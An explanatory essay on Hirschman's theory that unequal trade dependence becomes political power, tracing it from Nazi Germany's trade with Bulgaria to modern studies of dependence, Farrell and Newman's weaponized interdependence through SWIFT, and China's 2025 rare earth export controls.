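# Hirschman's influence effect: how unequal trade dependence becomes political power

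## Hirschman's argument: how ordinary trade creates power

The influence effect is the power that a country gains over its trading partners because they would suffer if it stopped trading with them. The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) named it during the Second World War. He distinguished it from the more familiar supply effect, which is the strength a country gains from the goods it imports, above all for war. For example, a state that imports oil, copper and grain can equip and feed a larger army. If it also buys most of a neighbour's harvest, it gains influence over the neighbour's government, which has to consider that its farmers could lose their main buyer if it signs a treaty with one of that state's rivals.

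Hirschman had personal reasons to study German trade. He grew up in a Jewish family in Berlin and left for Paris in 1933, two months after Hitler took power. Over the next seven years he studied in Paris, London and Trieste, fought in Spain, served in the French army and worked in Marseille with the American journalist Varian Fry, helping refugees escape the Nazis. In *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe*, the historian of economics Alacevich (2024) recounts how Hirschman then fled to Lisbon on a Lithuanian passport and reached Berkeley on a Rockefeller fellowship to work with the economist John Condliffe. There, in 1941–42, he wrote his first book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which the University of California Press published in 1945.

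Few people noticed Hirschman's book at first. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, counts a single brief summary in a political science journal. That slightly understates the book's reception, since the economist Wolfgang Stolper reviewed it very favourably in 1946. It found its main readership in the 1970s, when scholars began to study trade and state power together. Economists have recently returned to it as well. Ernest Liu and David Yang are testing Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

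His case was Germany's trade drive in south-eastern Europe. The Depression had wrecked the market for the region's farm products, and Germany offered to buy them. Between 1934 and 1938, German imports rose from 33.7 to 84.3 million reichsmarks from Bulgaria, from 59 to 140.4 million from Romania, and from 36.3 to 107.9 million from Yugoslavia, according to Vera Asenova's doctoral thesis on Bulgaria, *Small State Autonomy in Hierarchical Regimes* (2013). At a conference in Bergen in August 1939, one delegate after another from the smaller countries told the trade economist Jacob Viner much the same story. They had entered the deals nervously, had been pleased with them for two or three years, and had then come under growing pressure, first for better prices and later over national policy.

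### The right to stop

Hirschman's argument starts from the power of every sovereign state to stop its own trade. A government can ban exports, refuse import licences or close its ports. Without this power, the German government could not have used its merchants' purchases of Bulgarian tobacco as a bargaining tool, and the purchases would have been a matter between the merchants and the growers. Because the government could stop the trade, every contract the merchants signed also gave it something to take away. A government can benefit from the possibility of a stoppage, meaning the interruption of trade by one side, without carrying it out, as long as its partner knows that it could.

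Because Hirschman traced the problem to national economic sovereignty, he called for a frontal attack on it and wanted to take the administration of international economic relations out of national hands. He did not explain how this could be done, and decades later he conceded that he had relied on a deus ex machina.

Bulgaria was sovereign too, and could stop selling as lawfully as Germany could stop buying. The right to stop trading gives a country leverage, the capacity to obtain concessions by threatening a stoppage, only when dependence is asymmetric, meaning that the stoppage would hurt its partner much more than itself.

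### What a partner stands to lose

Economists had long measured a country's gain from trade as the difference between what it can have with the trade and what it could have without it. Hirschman pointed out that the country would lose this same amount if the trade stopped. Every improvement in the terms Bulgaria got from Germany therefore made Bulgaria both richer and more exposed. The relevant gain is net of what the country could produce instead, since land that grew tobacco for Germany could have grown something else. It is also the gain from the whole trade, because a stoppage takes away everything, including the machine part a mill can't run without, whereas a tariff removes only the least valuable part of the trade, the last few tonnes that were barely worth shipping.

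The net gain from trade is the difference between an economy with that trade and one that has adjusted to losing it, but the adjustment itself can be the worst part. After a stoppage, tobacco growers have to learn another crop or look for work in town. Bulgarian growers had few alternatives. Asenova reports that over 80% of the population was rural and that industry accounted for only 5% of exports. A long, painful adjustment makes a threat to stop trade more powerful even where the permanent loss would be bearable, because a government facing rural anger this winter may take little comfort from a recovery in five years.

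People who make their living from the trade also have a vested interest in keeping it, and they will press their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer. Bulgaria is again a fair example. From 1935 the law required the country's exporters to belong to a single union, which worked closely with the ministries. Its president, Hristo Yotsov, came from the family behind Bulgaria's biggest egg-exporting firm, and eggs went mainly to Germany and the other countries with which Bulgaria had special payment agreements. Asenova also finds that the Bulgarian state balanced exporters' interests against German demands and officially aimed to sell in as many foreign markets as possible, so these exporters were not simply Germany's lobby.

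The argument so far assumes that a country cannot replace the trade it loses. If Bulgaria could have sold the same tobacco to someone else at the same price, a German threat would have been empty. So the threat also depends on how hard it is to substitute, which means replacing a lost market or supplier with another or with home production. That difficulty depends mostly on the size of the two countries.

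In 1938 Germany took 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for about 1 to 1.5% of Germany's trade. Bulgaria sold Germany 84.3 million reichsmarks of goods and bought 56.4 million in return, but these amounts were a much smaller share of Germany's trade because its total trade was much larger. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have had to replace the lost exports by selling about 144% more to its other customers, who bought only 41% of its exports. It would also have had to more than double its imports from the rest of the world. Germany would have had to buy roughly 1.5% more from its other suppliers and find new buyers for about 1% of its exports.

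On this reasoning, a power-seeking state should prefer to trade with small countries, since the same amount of trade is a larger share of their total. It should also prefer poor countries, because the same gain means more to people who have little, and their workers have fewer other jobs to go to. Poor neighbours also tend to sell the same few crops, so they have little reason to buy from one another. Hirschman built one index to measure whether large traders favoured small partners, and another to measure how far a country concentrated its trade on a few partners.

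### The list of policies

From these conditions Hirschman drew up a table of what a state seeking influence through trade should do. A simplified version follows.

| Aim | Policy |
|---|---|
| Make the partner's gain large | Sell what it cannot easily get elsewhere; trade with poor countries |
| Make adjustment slow and painful | Choose partners whose workers and capital cannot easily move; encourage them to specialise in exports they have little use for at home |
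| Create vested interests | Tie the income of powerful groups to the trade |
| Make other buyers hard to find | Trade with small countries; buy goods with little demand elsewhere; pay above world prices |
| Make other suppliers hard to find | Trade on a bilateral basis; sell goods that need the seller's own parts |

The University of California Press describes the book as deducing these principles from theory and then comparing them with German practice. The principles fit that practice well, but the match is slightly less impressive than this sequence suggests, because Hirschman had written about bilateral trade agreements for Condliffe before the war and knew what he would find.

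Paying above world prices raises the partner's gain from trade and makes the buyer harder to replace, though it looks more like bad business than the other policies do. Farmers who get the German price expand onto land where costs are higher, wages and other prices rise, and their crops eventually become too expensive for other buyers. The economist Antonin Basch complained in 1943 that Germany had separated the region's prices from the world market this way. The policy also costs little when the partner is small. An extra 10% on everything Germany bought from Bulgaria in 1938 would have cost 8.4 million reichsmarks, about 0.15% of the German import bill, and raised Bulgaria's export earnings by about 6%.

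Scholars disagree about what Germany really paid. Asenova traces the debate from Paul Einzig, who in 1938 called the whole system exploitation, to later, more mixed findings. Charles Kindleberger found that Germany paid above world prices for certain goods it wanted, such as Bulgarian tobacco and Romanian oil, and very low prices for some goods that had few other markets. Larry Neal used an index, set at 100 for 1929, that rises when a country's exports buy more German goods. Romania's figure rose from 54 in 1934 to 77 in 1937, and Hungary's from 90 in 1933 to 111 in 1935. Neal warned against relying on such numbers because Germany was paying in what he called "funny money".

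Germany and Bulgaria traded through bilateral clearing, so no currency crossed the border. A German importer of Bulgarian tobacco paid reichsmarks into an account at the German central bank, and the Bulgarian central bank paid the exporter in leva. When a Bulgarian mill bought German goods, the process ran in reverse. If Germany bought more than it sold, as it did in 1938 by 27.9 million reichsmarks, Bulgaria built up a balance of marks that it could not freely change into pounds or dollars. The obvious way to use them was to buy more from Germany. Selling to Germany therefore led Bulgaria to import more from Germany too, and a Bulgarian government thinking of leaving the arrangement had to consider what would happen to its unspent marks. The political economist Jonathan Kirshner argues that, for this reason, a country stood to lose more by leaving as the trade grew.

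Governments had some choice. Bulgaria, Hungary and Greece paid their exporters at once, in effect issuing money against the blocked marks, while Romania and Yugoslavia made exporters wait. Neal thinks clearing gave the countries that paid at once the best available means of financing a recovery, which is a reason to doubt that Germany simply forced the system on them. Paying at once also gave their central banks an interest in the value of the mark.

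Discouraging a partner's industry is harder to present as a favour. A country with factories can adjust faster when trade stops, because it can make some of what it used to import, and its farmers can sell to buyers at home or take factory work. Delegates Viner met at Bergen in 1939 told him that the later German pressure included control over what their countries produced, shifting it from manufactures to the food and raw materials Germany needed most.

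Arms sales fit the bottom row of the table. An army that has bought German guns needs German spare parts and ammunition, and it cannot change supplier during a crisis. Each sale makes the next more likely, and the officers who depend on the deliveries have a vested interest in keeping them going. After 1935, Bulgaria received military deliveries from Germany through a commission at its central bank.

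### When the two effects conflict

A state that wants war materials should buy them as cheaply as possible and keep its own steel and machinery at home, whereas one that wants influence should trade generously, selling its partners what they most need and buying what nobody else will take. Buying Bulgarian tobacco helped Germany make friends among the growers but did little for its war economy, which was short of oil and metals. A successful search for supplies can also make a state dependent on its suppliers, because the more it gains from a trade, the more it would lose if the trade stopped.

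Trading with small countries eases much of this. Generosity costs little there, as the 10% example shows, and a large state that spreads its purchases over several small suppliers does not depend heavily on any one of them. It can also get its partners to produce what it needs. If Romanian or Bulgarian farmers switch to a crop that Germany wants for war, at a price that only Germany will pay, Germany gets the supplies and the farmers have no other customer. Trading with neighbours also helps, because goods that come overland can keep arriving during a naval blockade, and influence over a neighbour's government makes a political cutoff less likely.

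The two sides may also want different things from the same exchange. Trading cameras for oil can please consumers in one country and better supply the army of the other. A state can also pursue the two aims in sequence, offering favourable terms at first and harder ones once its partners can no longer leave easily. Alacevich interprets Hirschman's account of power-seeking states this way, and this reading matches what Viner heard.

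Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined Germany's secret foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect, and that massive exploitation generally began with military occupation. This is strong evidence against Einzig's exploitation thesis. It is weaker evidence against the influence effect, because a state that is still building up dependence should leave its partners a good part of the gain from trade. To refute Hirschman, one would need to show that Bulgaria could have stopped trading with Germany without much loss.

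### No master plan needed

Hirschman thought Germany could have made its trading partners dependent without planning to. A country short of foreign currency and anxious about food has ordinary reasons to sign clearing agreements and buy grain from its neighbours at a good price, and its partners become dependent whether or not anyone intends it. The methods were also not limited to dictatorships. In his prewar notes for Condliffe, Hirschman observed that Fascist Italy was among the last countries to adopt exchange controls and that Britain had done much to spread bilateral agreements. In the preface to the 1980 edition, he wrote that the Nazis had not perverted the international economic system but had "capitalized on one of its potentialities".

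This set him apart from contemporaries such as the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who saw the same trade policy as specifically German. *Revisiting Albert O. Hirschman on Trade and Development*, in American Affairs, draws this contrast and cites one of Hirschman's cases from outside Germany, in which dependence on a single trading partner did not require a plan of conquest. After independence, Ireland still did most of its trade with Britain, and when it tried to buy from more countries, its exports to Britain fell only very slightly.

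Ritschl attributes south-eastern Europe's dependence on the German market partly to the collapse of the region's trade with the Soviet Union, and his adjusted figures show a regional pattern much like that of 1913. If he is right, much of the dependence existed before the Nazis did anything to create it. That would make the table of policies less convincing as history, but it would support the claim that normal trade is enough to create power.

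## When unequal dependence wins concessions, and when it fails

Hirschman assumed that a government facing a ruinous stoppage of trade would make political concessions to avoid it. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner disputed this in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988). He argued that a state can depend on a trade far less than its partner does and still get no political influence from it. It gets influence only if both states do better by exchanging economic benefits for a political concession than by bargaining over the gains from trade alone. For that, the concession must help the state that gets it more than it hurts the state that makes it, and whether it does is unrelated to which state depends more on the trade.

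Suppose country A gains 20 a year from its trade with country B, and B gains 80, so a stoppage would hurt B four times as much. The two governments have already bargained over the terms, and the split reflects all of their bargaining power. (A may have settled for 20 because it was impatient, which Wagner notes can happen to the side that needs the deal less.) A now wants B's vote at the United Nations. If the vote would hurt B by 15 and benefit A by 10, they can't agree, because B wants at least 15 in better trade terms and A will give at most 10. If it would hurt B by 10 and benefit A by 15, any trade concession worth between 10 and 15 suits both. Swapping the 20 and the 80 changes neither result, because neither number enters the calculation.

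A can't win B's vote by threatening to stop trading, because A already got what it could from that threat when it bargained over the terms. If A could still make B cast a vote that B would pay 15 to avoid, it could have demanded the 15 in money instead, and it would rather have the 15 than a vote it values at 10.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that A has already used its bargaining power. Private firms set the terms of most trade, and they don't consider what their government could extract by threatening to stop it. Trade agreements may also forbid a government to raise its tariffs. In Wagner's view, a large state that charges the optimal tariff, the one that earns it the most at its partners' expense, has no bargaining power left to use for political influence. A state with a lower tariff still has some.

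In the same illustration, suppose that merchants' prices produced the gains of 20 for A and 80 for B, and that a treaty stops A from improving its terms. A can ask only for the vote, which costs B 15 and is worth 10 to A. A standard prediction in bargaining theory, due to the mathematician John Nash, is that two sides choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. Without the vote, the product is 20 × 80 = 1,600. With it, A has 30 and B has 65, which makes 1,950, so B gives way. If A instead gains 80 and B gains 20, the vote would leave A with 90 and B with 5, a product of only 450, so B refuses. Under these conditions, asymmetric dependence determines whether A gets the vote, as Hirschman thought.

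For Wagner, Germany's high prices for Bulgarian crops are easy to explain, because a government that overpays for tobacco and gets political favours in return has bought those favours. Some readers thought Hirschman meant only this. Wagner disagreed, pointing out that Hirschman had denied that such subsidies were necessary. Wagner added that trading subsidies for favours would be a poor reason to limit national sovereignty.

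### What a hegemon can ask for

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a hegemon, a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships, choosing between taking money and making political demands. In the model, foreign firms buy from several suppliers and are tempted not to pay. A supplier on its own can only refuse future orders, so it limits how much it delivers. The hegemon gets all the suppliers within its reach to cut off any firm that cheats one of them. Firms then have more to lose by cheating, so suppliers can safely deliver more and the firms earn more. The hegemon makes each firm a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of this extra value, in money or in some other form, and the firm accepts if it does no worse than by refusing.

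One of their examples is China's Belt and Road Initiative, a lending programme for developing countries. A government that defaults on a Chinese loan also puts its trade with China at risk. This makes it safer for China to lend, and China can ask for political concessions in return. The IMF (2026) gives the same example and adds that a threat to withhold one input can work, but threats are more powerful when a country controls several related inputs, such as intermediate goods and capital.

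Wagner's condition reappears in this model. The hegemon's power is limited, so it takes money from industries that matter little to the rest of the world economy and asks other industries to change what they do. It gains most where a demand does the target little harm and benefits the hegemon a lot. For example, the United States pressed European firms to stop buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Each firm considered only its own cost of switching. But Huawei's technology is more useful to each firm when more firms use it, so every firm that dropped it also made it less attractive in countries that Washington could not pressure. The United States therefore gained more than the firms lost, and it didn't have to pay them to switch.

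The model's basic version is about rewards that the hegemon can withdraw, which is some way from Hirschman's stoppage. In a simpler version, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, calculate what a small country loses when a hegemon stops selling to it:

loss = β/(σ − 1) × ln[1/(1 − Ω)]

Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the goods the hegemon can withhold. σ, which is above 1 here, measures how easily the country can replace those goods, and β measures how its output grows as it uses more inputs. Raising Ω from 10% to 50% makes the loss from a stoppage 6.6 times as large, and lowering σ from 5 to 2 quadruples it. This loss limits what the hegemon can demand, because the country would rather suffer the stoppage than make a concession that harms it more.

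The hegemon must also be willing to carry out the threat, although this would hurt its own exporters. A state that threatens many countries over many years has a reason to follow through, because backing down once would encourage the others to refuse its demands. Wagner's A doesn't have this reason, because it faces a single partner only once.

### Why the weaker side may refuse

In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own book for leaving out the reaction that dependence provokes. The weaker country may want independence more than the stronger country wants to dominate it, and may accept heavy losses to stay independent. It also focuses more closely on the relationship. Trade between Germany and Bulgaria, for example, mattered far more to Bulgaria than to Germany. A great power has to deal with the whole world, while a small country can assign its best diplomats to its one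 or two most important partners.

The first of these points fits easily into Wagner's bargain, though Wagner thought Hirschman's reasons lay outside the bargaining process. A country that resents taking orders counts the humiliation as part of the cost of complying. If this raises the cost of the vote from 10 to 16, A will no longer offer enough to get it.

Attention can also reduce dependence, because a government that worries about a supplier has a reason to look for another one. China's drive to replace American chips is a current example. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, find the same behaviour more generally by studying how countries changed their trade with a partner after a close election there changed relations between them. When relations got worse, these countries reduced their dependence on the partner, mostly by importing less. A one-standard-deviation fall in political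 alignment was enough to move a country from the middle of the range of power over its partner to the 85th percentile. The elections probably caused the shift, because the voters were in one country and the trade policy was in another.

Such a retreat could make disputes more likely to escalate. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, estimate that thirty years of growing dependence on Chinese products and markets made disputes with China more costly for the United States. Less trade would reduce the concessions Washington has to make to keep the peace, but it would also give both governments less to lose from a dispute.

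### Measuring dependence

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished two kinds of dependence. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers from a change abroad before its government has altered its policies. Vulnerability is how much it still suffers after the government has done what it can. Two countries that each buy a third of their oil from the same seller are about equally sensitive to an embargo, but the one that can open its own wells within a year is less vulnerable. A threat can exploit vulnerability, or it can exploit sensitivity alone if the government doesn't expect to stay in power long enough to adjust.

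Hirschman's concentration index shows whether a country trades with few partners, but it doesn't directly measure whether the country could replace them or how much a stoppage would hurt the other side. The index is 100 times the square root of the sum of each partner's squared share of the country's trade. A country with one partner scores 100, and a country with ten equal partners scores about 32. Bulgaria's exports in 1938 score at least 59, because Germany alone took 59% of them. Economists now use a version without the square root, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, mainly to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

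Liu and Yang try to fill both gaps. For each pair of countries, they take the share of one country's imports that comes from the other and give more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They then subtract the same figure for the other country to get their measure of power. They calculate it for trade in goods from 2001 to 2021.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, instead simulate the stoppages. They use a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, covering 80 economies with 50 industries each, and cut the trade between each pair of economies in turn, for a total of 3,160 stoppages. Each stoppage removes 90% of the pair's trade, because some always gets through. Buyers and sellers then turn to their other partners, but cannot replace 30% of the lost trade. Prices stay fixed. A factory short of one input produces less, so its customers run short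 too, and the damage spreads until the model settles. Because the simulation gives nobody time to build a new factory, it measures something closer to sensitivity than to vulnerability, the term Bhattathiripad and Veetil use.

In the median pair, one side's loss as a share of its economy is 4.4 times the other's. Only one pair in seven is close to balanced. Some of the losses are very large for one side and barely noticeable for the other:

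| Side that loses more | Loss (% of its economic activity) | Other side | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 11.5 | China | 0.4 |
| Mexico | 10.9 | United States | 0.6 |
| Canada | 9.3 | United States | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 5.6 | China | 0.9 |
| China | 1.4 | United States | 0.6 |
| South Korea | 1.2 | Australia | 0.8 |

Most of this comes from size, as Hirschman expected, and the larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs. What the two sides trade matters more when they are similar in size. The smaller economy is stronger in 23% of pairs where neither is more than twice as large as the other. South Korea's economy, for example, is a third larger than Australia's, but South Korea buys mostly fuel and ores from Australia, and its factories can't run without them.

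The trade balance explains almost none of the power imbalance between two countries. The country with the surplus is the stronger side in only 54% of pairs. Bhattathiripad and Veetil score each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal losses. The median absolute score is 0.63, and balancing a pair's trade typically changes its score by only 0.01. Losing a dollar of inputs reduces a country's economic activity by about 2.7 dollars, compared with 1.6 for a dollar of lost sales. But many imports are finished goods, and losing those doesn't stop production at home. For the median country, these two effects roughly cancel out.

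### Why the two studies disagree about the United States

Bhattathiripad and Veetil find the United States stronger than all 79 of its partners, and China stronger than 78 of them. Liu and Yang find that China has much more power over most countries than its GDP would suggest, and that the United States has less than its GDP would suggest over almost all of them. These results are partly compatible, since a country can be stronger than its partners and still have less power than its size predicts. They conflict on which of the two countries has more power over the other. Liu and Yang put China ahead from 2001 to 2020, while Bhattathiripad and Veetil put the United States ahead in 2022.

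The difference in dates is unlikely to explain this. Liu and Yang's main measure counts only the harm a country can do by refusing to sell. In their basic model, an exporter that loses a customer loses nothing, because it hires workers only once the sale is certain. Bhattathiripad and Veetil also count the harm from losing customers, which in their simulation makes up three fifths of China's loss when trade with the United States stops. American households buy many Chinese consumer goods, which gives Washington power as a buyer that Liu and Yang's main measure leaves out.

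They also measure losses against different totals. Liu and Yang divide by a country's imports, so a country that makes most of what it uses looks as dependent as one that imports nearly everything, if both buy from the same places. Bhattathiripad and Veetil divide by the whole economy, which favours the United States. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's table also includes services, and their model follows shortages from one industry to the next, whereas producers in Liu and Yang's model use only labour.

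The most serious problem for Hirschman's question is that Liu and Yang's measure leaves out lost customers. Germany's hold over Bulgaria came largely from buying its crops. Liu and Yang argue that an exporter's loss is small when markets are competitive, but they concede that it may not be when sellers earn more than their costs. Germany paid Bulgarian growers above the world price to give them such a margin. Liu and Yang also find that measures based on exports are closely related to their main one. Their measure is still a good guide to what China could do by withholding goods, and Bhattathiripad and Veetil's is better for a complete break in trade.

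Neither study treats the European Union as one country. Yang told the Harvard Gazette that each member alone is weaker than China but that the Union acting together would be stronger. He doubted it was a coincidence that China usually deals with the members one by one.

### Who gives way

A government can refuse to make concessions even when a simulation shows that a trade stoppage would hurt it badly. Bhattathiripad and Veetil compare their estimates with 36 decisions to begin trade sanctions between 1998 and 2022. The stronger side began the sanctions in 32 of those cases, and in 170 of 185 episodes in a larger database.

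This is weaker evidence than it looks, even about who starts sanctions. The United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions, and they are stronger than nearly everyone. The other countries were the stronger side in 16 of their 19 decisions, but many of them are large too. In the 2022 figures, Russia is stronger than 72 of its 79 partners and India is stronger than 73, so either would be the stronger side about nine times in ten if it picked a target at random.

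The exceptions include India, which restricted trade with China in 2020, and Pakistan, which did the same to India in 2019. Each acted from a much weaker position and after a political shock. The sides were almost equal when Saudi Arabia acted against Canada in 2018 and when China halted mineral exports to Japan in 2010. Bhattathiripad and Veetil also list nine retaliations, six of them by a weaker country against the one that had sanctioned it. These governments accepted further losses rather than giving in, a response Hirschman had described in 1978.

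Lists of sanctions also leave out the threats that worked best. In Liu and Yang's model, the two governments foresee the damage sanctions would do and agree on a concession first, so sanctions never happen. A country that yields quietly would not appear in either set of sanctions, while one that refuses might appear twice, as a target and as a retaliator.

Liu and Yang therefore look at contacts between governments, using millions of events from news reports. When the power gap between two countries grows by one standard deviation, their contacts rise by 38% on average in the following year, or by 19% for the median pair. The effect is larger for goods that are hard to replace. The result is similar when they predict changes in power from the goods a country imported before 2000 and each exporter's later sales to the rest of the world, which makes it less likely that the contacts caused the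 trade. But the contacts include visits, offers to mediate and requests, such as Thailand's request in 2011 that Japan give a visa to its exiled former prime minister. Contact should increase if dependence produces bargaining, but the increase does not show who got what. Liu and Yang say they cannot judge the outcomes, because they don't observe what would have happened without the contact.

During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. Clayton and colleagues cite this as a threat that worked, though it concerned financial help rather than trade. Britain had no time to find another lender because a currency crisis could have begun within days.

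## From pairs of countries to networks: Farrell and Newman's chokepoints

In 2012 the United States had very little trade with Iran left to stop, so it had almost none of the influence that Germany once had over Bulgaria. Yet that year it helped cut Iran's main banks off from foreign banks. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used this case in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) to argue that scholars of economic power had paid too much attention to pairs of countries. A state also gains power from authority over a hub, a point in an economic network that many other participants must go through. It can use the hub to block a country's business with third parties, even if it trades little with that country itself.

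Suppose a country does 2% of its foreign trade with the United States and relies on a payment service under American authority for half of the rest. If Washington stops trading with the country, it loses that 2%. If Washington also bars it from the payment service, another 49% is at risk. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulations, which cut trade between two economies at a time, would measure only the first loss.

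Farrell and Newman's name for a state's use of hubs under its authority to watch or cut off others is weaponized interdependence.

### Why networks concentrate

A hub greatly reduces the number of connections a network needs. Linking 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while linking each of them to one central service takes 11,000. Newcomers tend to join the service that others already use, and each one that joins makes it more useful to the next. The firm that runs the hub also sees more of the market than anyone else, which is another reason to connect to it. A small early lead can therefore become a very large one. Leaving is hard even when a better service comes along, because a bank that switches gains nothing until the banks it deals with switch too.

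The history of SWIFT, the service that carries payment instructions between banks, fits this account well. Banks used to send these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own system, and its competitors worried about depending on it. A group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had about 11,000 users in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

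The banks avoided depending on a competitor by creating SWIFT, a network they all came to rely on. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network more widely, after which even more institutions relied on it. Neither the banks nor the regulators were trying to give any government power over others. But many of the most important hubs ended up within reach of the United States, because American firms led the relevant industries when the networks were forming.

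### Watching and cutting off

A hub gives a state two kinds of power. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. It is named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others use of the hub.

According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use either power only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's operators obey. If several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together. A state's institutions may also let it use one power but not the other.

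SWIFT shows how much the institutions matter. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for its records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. A later FBI subpoena also failed. Farrell told the economist Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that SWIFT could call on friends in the US Treasury, which then saw protecting the financial system from US security agencies as part of its job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury issued subpoenas itself. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which made the subpoenas especially hard to refuse. The Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist financing. The network had hardly changed, so this is good evidence that a hub on a state's territory is of limited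 use until the state has an agency willing and able to exploit it.

The chokepoint effect came later. In 2010 nineteen Iranian banks and another 25 Iranian institutions were using SWIFT. Early in 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it continued to serve them. The European Union, which was also worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned such service in March, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and it became a key part of the 2015 agreement. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to that agreement, because Iran was under an oil embargo and other sanctions at the same time. But if the Americans and Europeans had been able to close only their own markets, Iran could have turned to other financial partners.

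Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States and its allies could use both effects in financial messaging as long as they agreed. In 2018, however, the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened to sanction SWIFT. The European Union objected, but SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions anyway, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Washington apparently needed European consent less than the theory implies, probably because the banks that own SWIFT could not do without access to American finance.

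The United States could monitor internet traffic but could not cut other countries off from the network. Engineers had designed the internet so that data could be routed around any blockage, and many people, including President Clinton, thought no government could control it. But about 97% of the traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 cables, and in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. By one estimate, 70% of the world's web traffic passes through data centres in Northern Virginia. The National Security Agency used this concentration to spy on a large scale. Under a programme called PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, and the agency also collected data in bulk through telecoms companies such as AT&T. European governments also gathered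 intelligence, but they had fewer hubs and relied heavily on what the Americans chose to share.

Washington rarely tried to use the same companies to shut other countries out. It had committed itself to keeping online business free of government control, so it had few legal means of ordering a company to exclude anyone. It also did not want to, because successive administrations believed that an open internet would spread democracy and help American firms. They wrote exceptions into the Iran sanctions to keep some communication technology available there. This makes the internet a weaker test than SWIFT, since it is unclear whether Washington held back because it lacked the legal tools or because it lacked interest. If it had badly wanted the tools, it might have created them, as it did for surveillance after 2001.

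### What Hirschman had already noticed

Some of this is in Hirschman's 1945 book. He observed that Gibraltar, Suez and Singapore allowed Britain to stop other countries' trade as well as its own. He also pointed out that when trade between two countries must cross a third, the third gains influence over both and depends little on either in return. He was describing hubs, though he did not use the word. Farrell and Newman trace the study of bilateral dependence back to Keohane and Nye, whose book appeared more than thirty years after Hirschman's.

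Geography still creates this kind of power. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after American and Israeli strikes in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026) reported in July that it was still closed. Farrell and Newman used oil in 2019 as an example of a market without a single point of control, since buyers can choose among many sellers. However, several of those sellers ship through the same strait.

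Farrell and Newman acknowledge that the panopticon effect also has precedents. Before the First World War, British military planners could learn from London's banks and insurers where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt their flow. Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and made extensive plans to use that control against its enemies' economies. Germany tried to get around the British undersea cables by developing wireless.

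Farrell and Newman add an explanation of why ordinary business keeps producing hubs, and why some governments can use them while others can't. Britain had to acquire and garrison Gibraltar, whereas the US government didn't have to build SWIFT, and SWIFT's own staff carried out the disconnections. Farrell and Newman's argument also changes the advice for a weak country. Hirschman's Bulgaria could have made itself safer by selling its tobacco to more countries, but new customers give little protection against pressure through a hub, because their banks probably use SWIFT too.

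### China and the rare earths

In a 2022 interview, Farrell called China's position in rare earths an intermediate case of weaponized interdependence, a term he wanted to reserve for situations in which the victim has no good alternative. China does most of the world's mining and refining of these metals, which go into the powerful magnets used in cars, wind turbines and weapons. Processing them is dirty and dangerous, but other countries can do it, and Farrell expected them to move very quickly if China pressed its threat too hard.

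In April 2025, China responded to President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for products such as magnets. It had been extending its controls on minerals since 2023, usually after Washington tightened its rules on chip technology or raised tariffs. This time supplies fell sharply almost everywhere. Teer (2026), in *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*, suggests that China may have restricted supplies to other countries to hurt American arms makers, who could otherwise have bought the same materials through them. Resale makes it harder to target one country by dominating a commodity than by controlling a hub. SWIFT could disconnect Iran's banks without disconnecting any others, but a European buyer can resell magnets to an American company.

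The pressure worked. That spring Washington softened its restrictions on chip-design software, jet engines and certain AI chips, according to Arcesati in *Avoiding a race to the bottom*. In October China announced much broader rules, covering five more rare earths, equipment for refining and making magnets, and some foreign products made with Chinese materials or technology, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's critical raw materials predicament*. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until November 2026. Before and during the meeting, it obtained lower American tariffs, a halt to new technology restrictions and the removal of some old ones.

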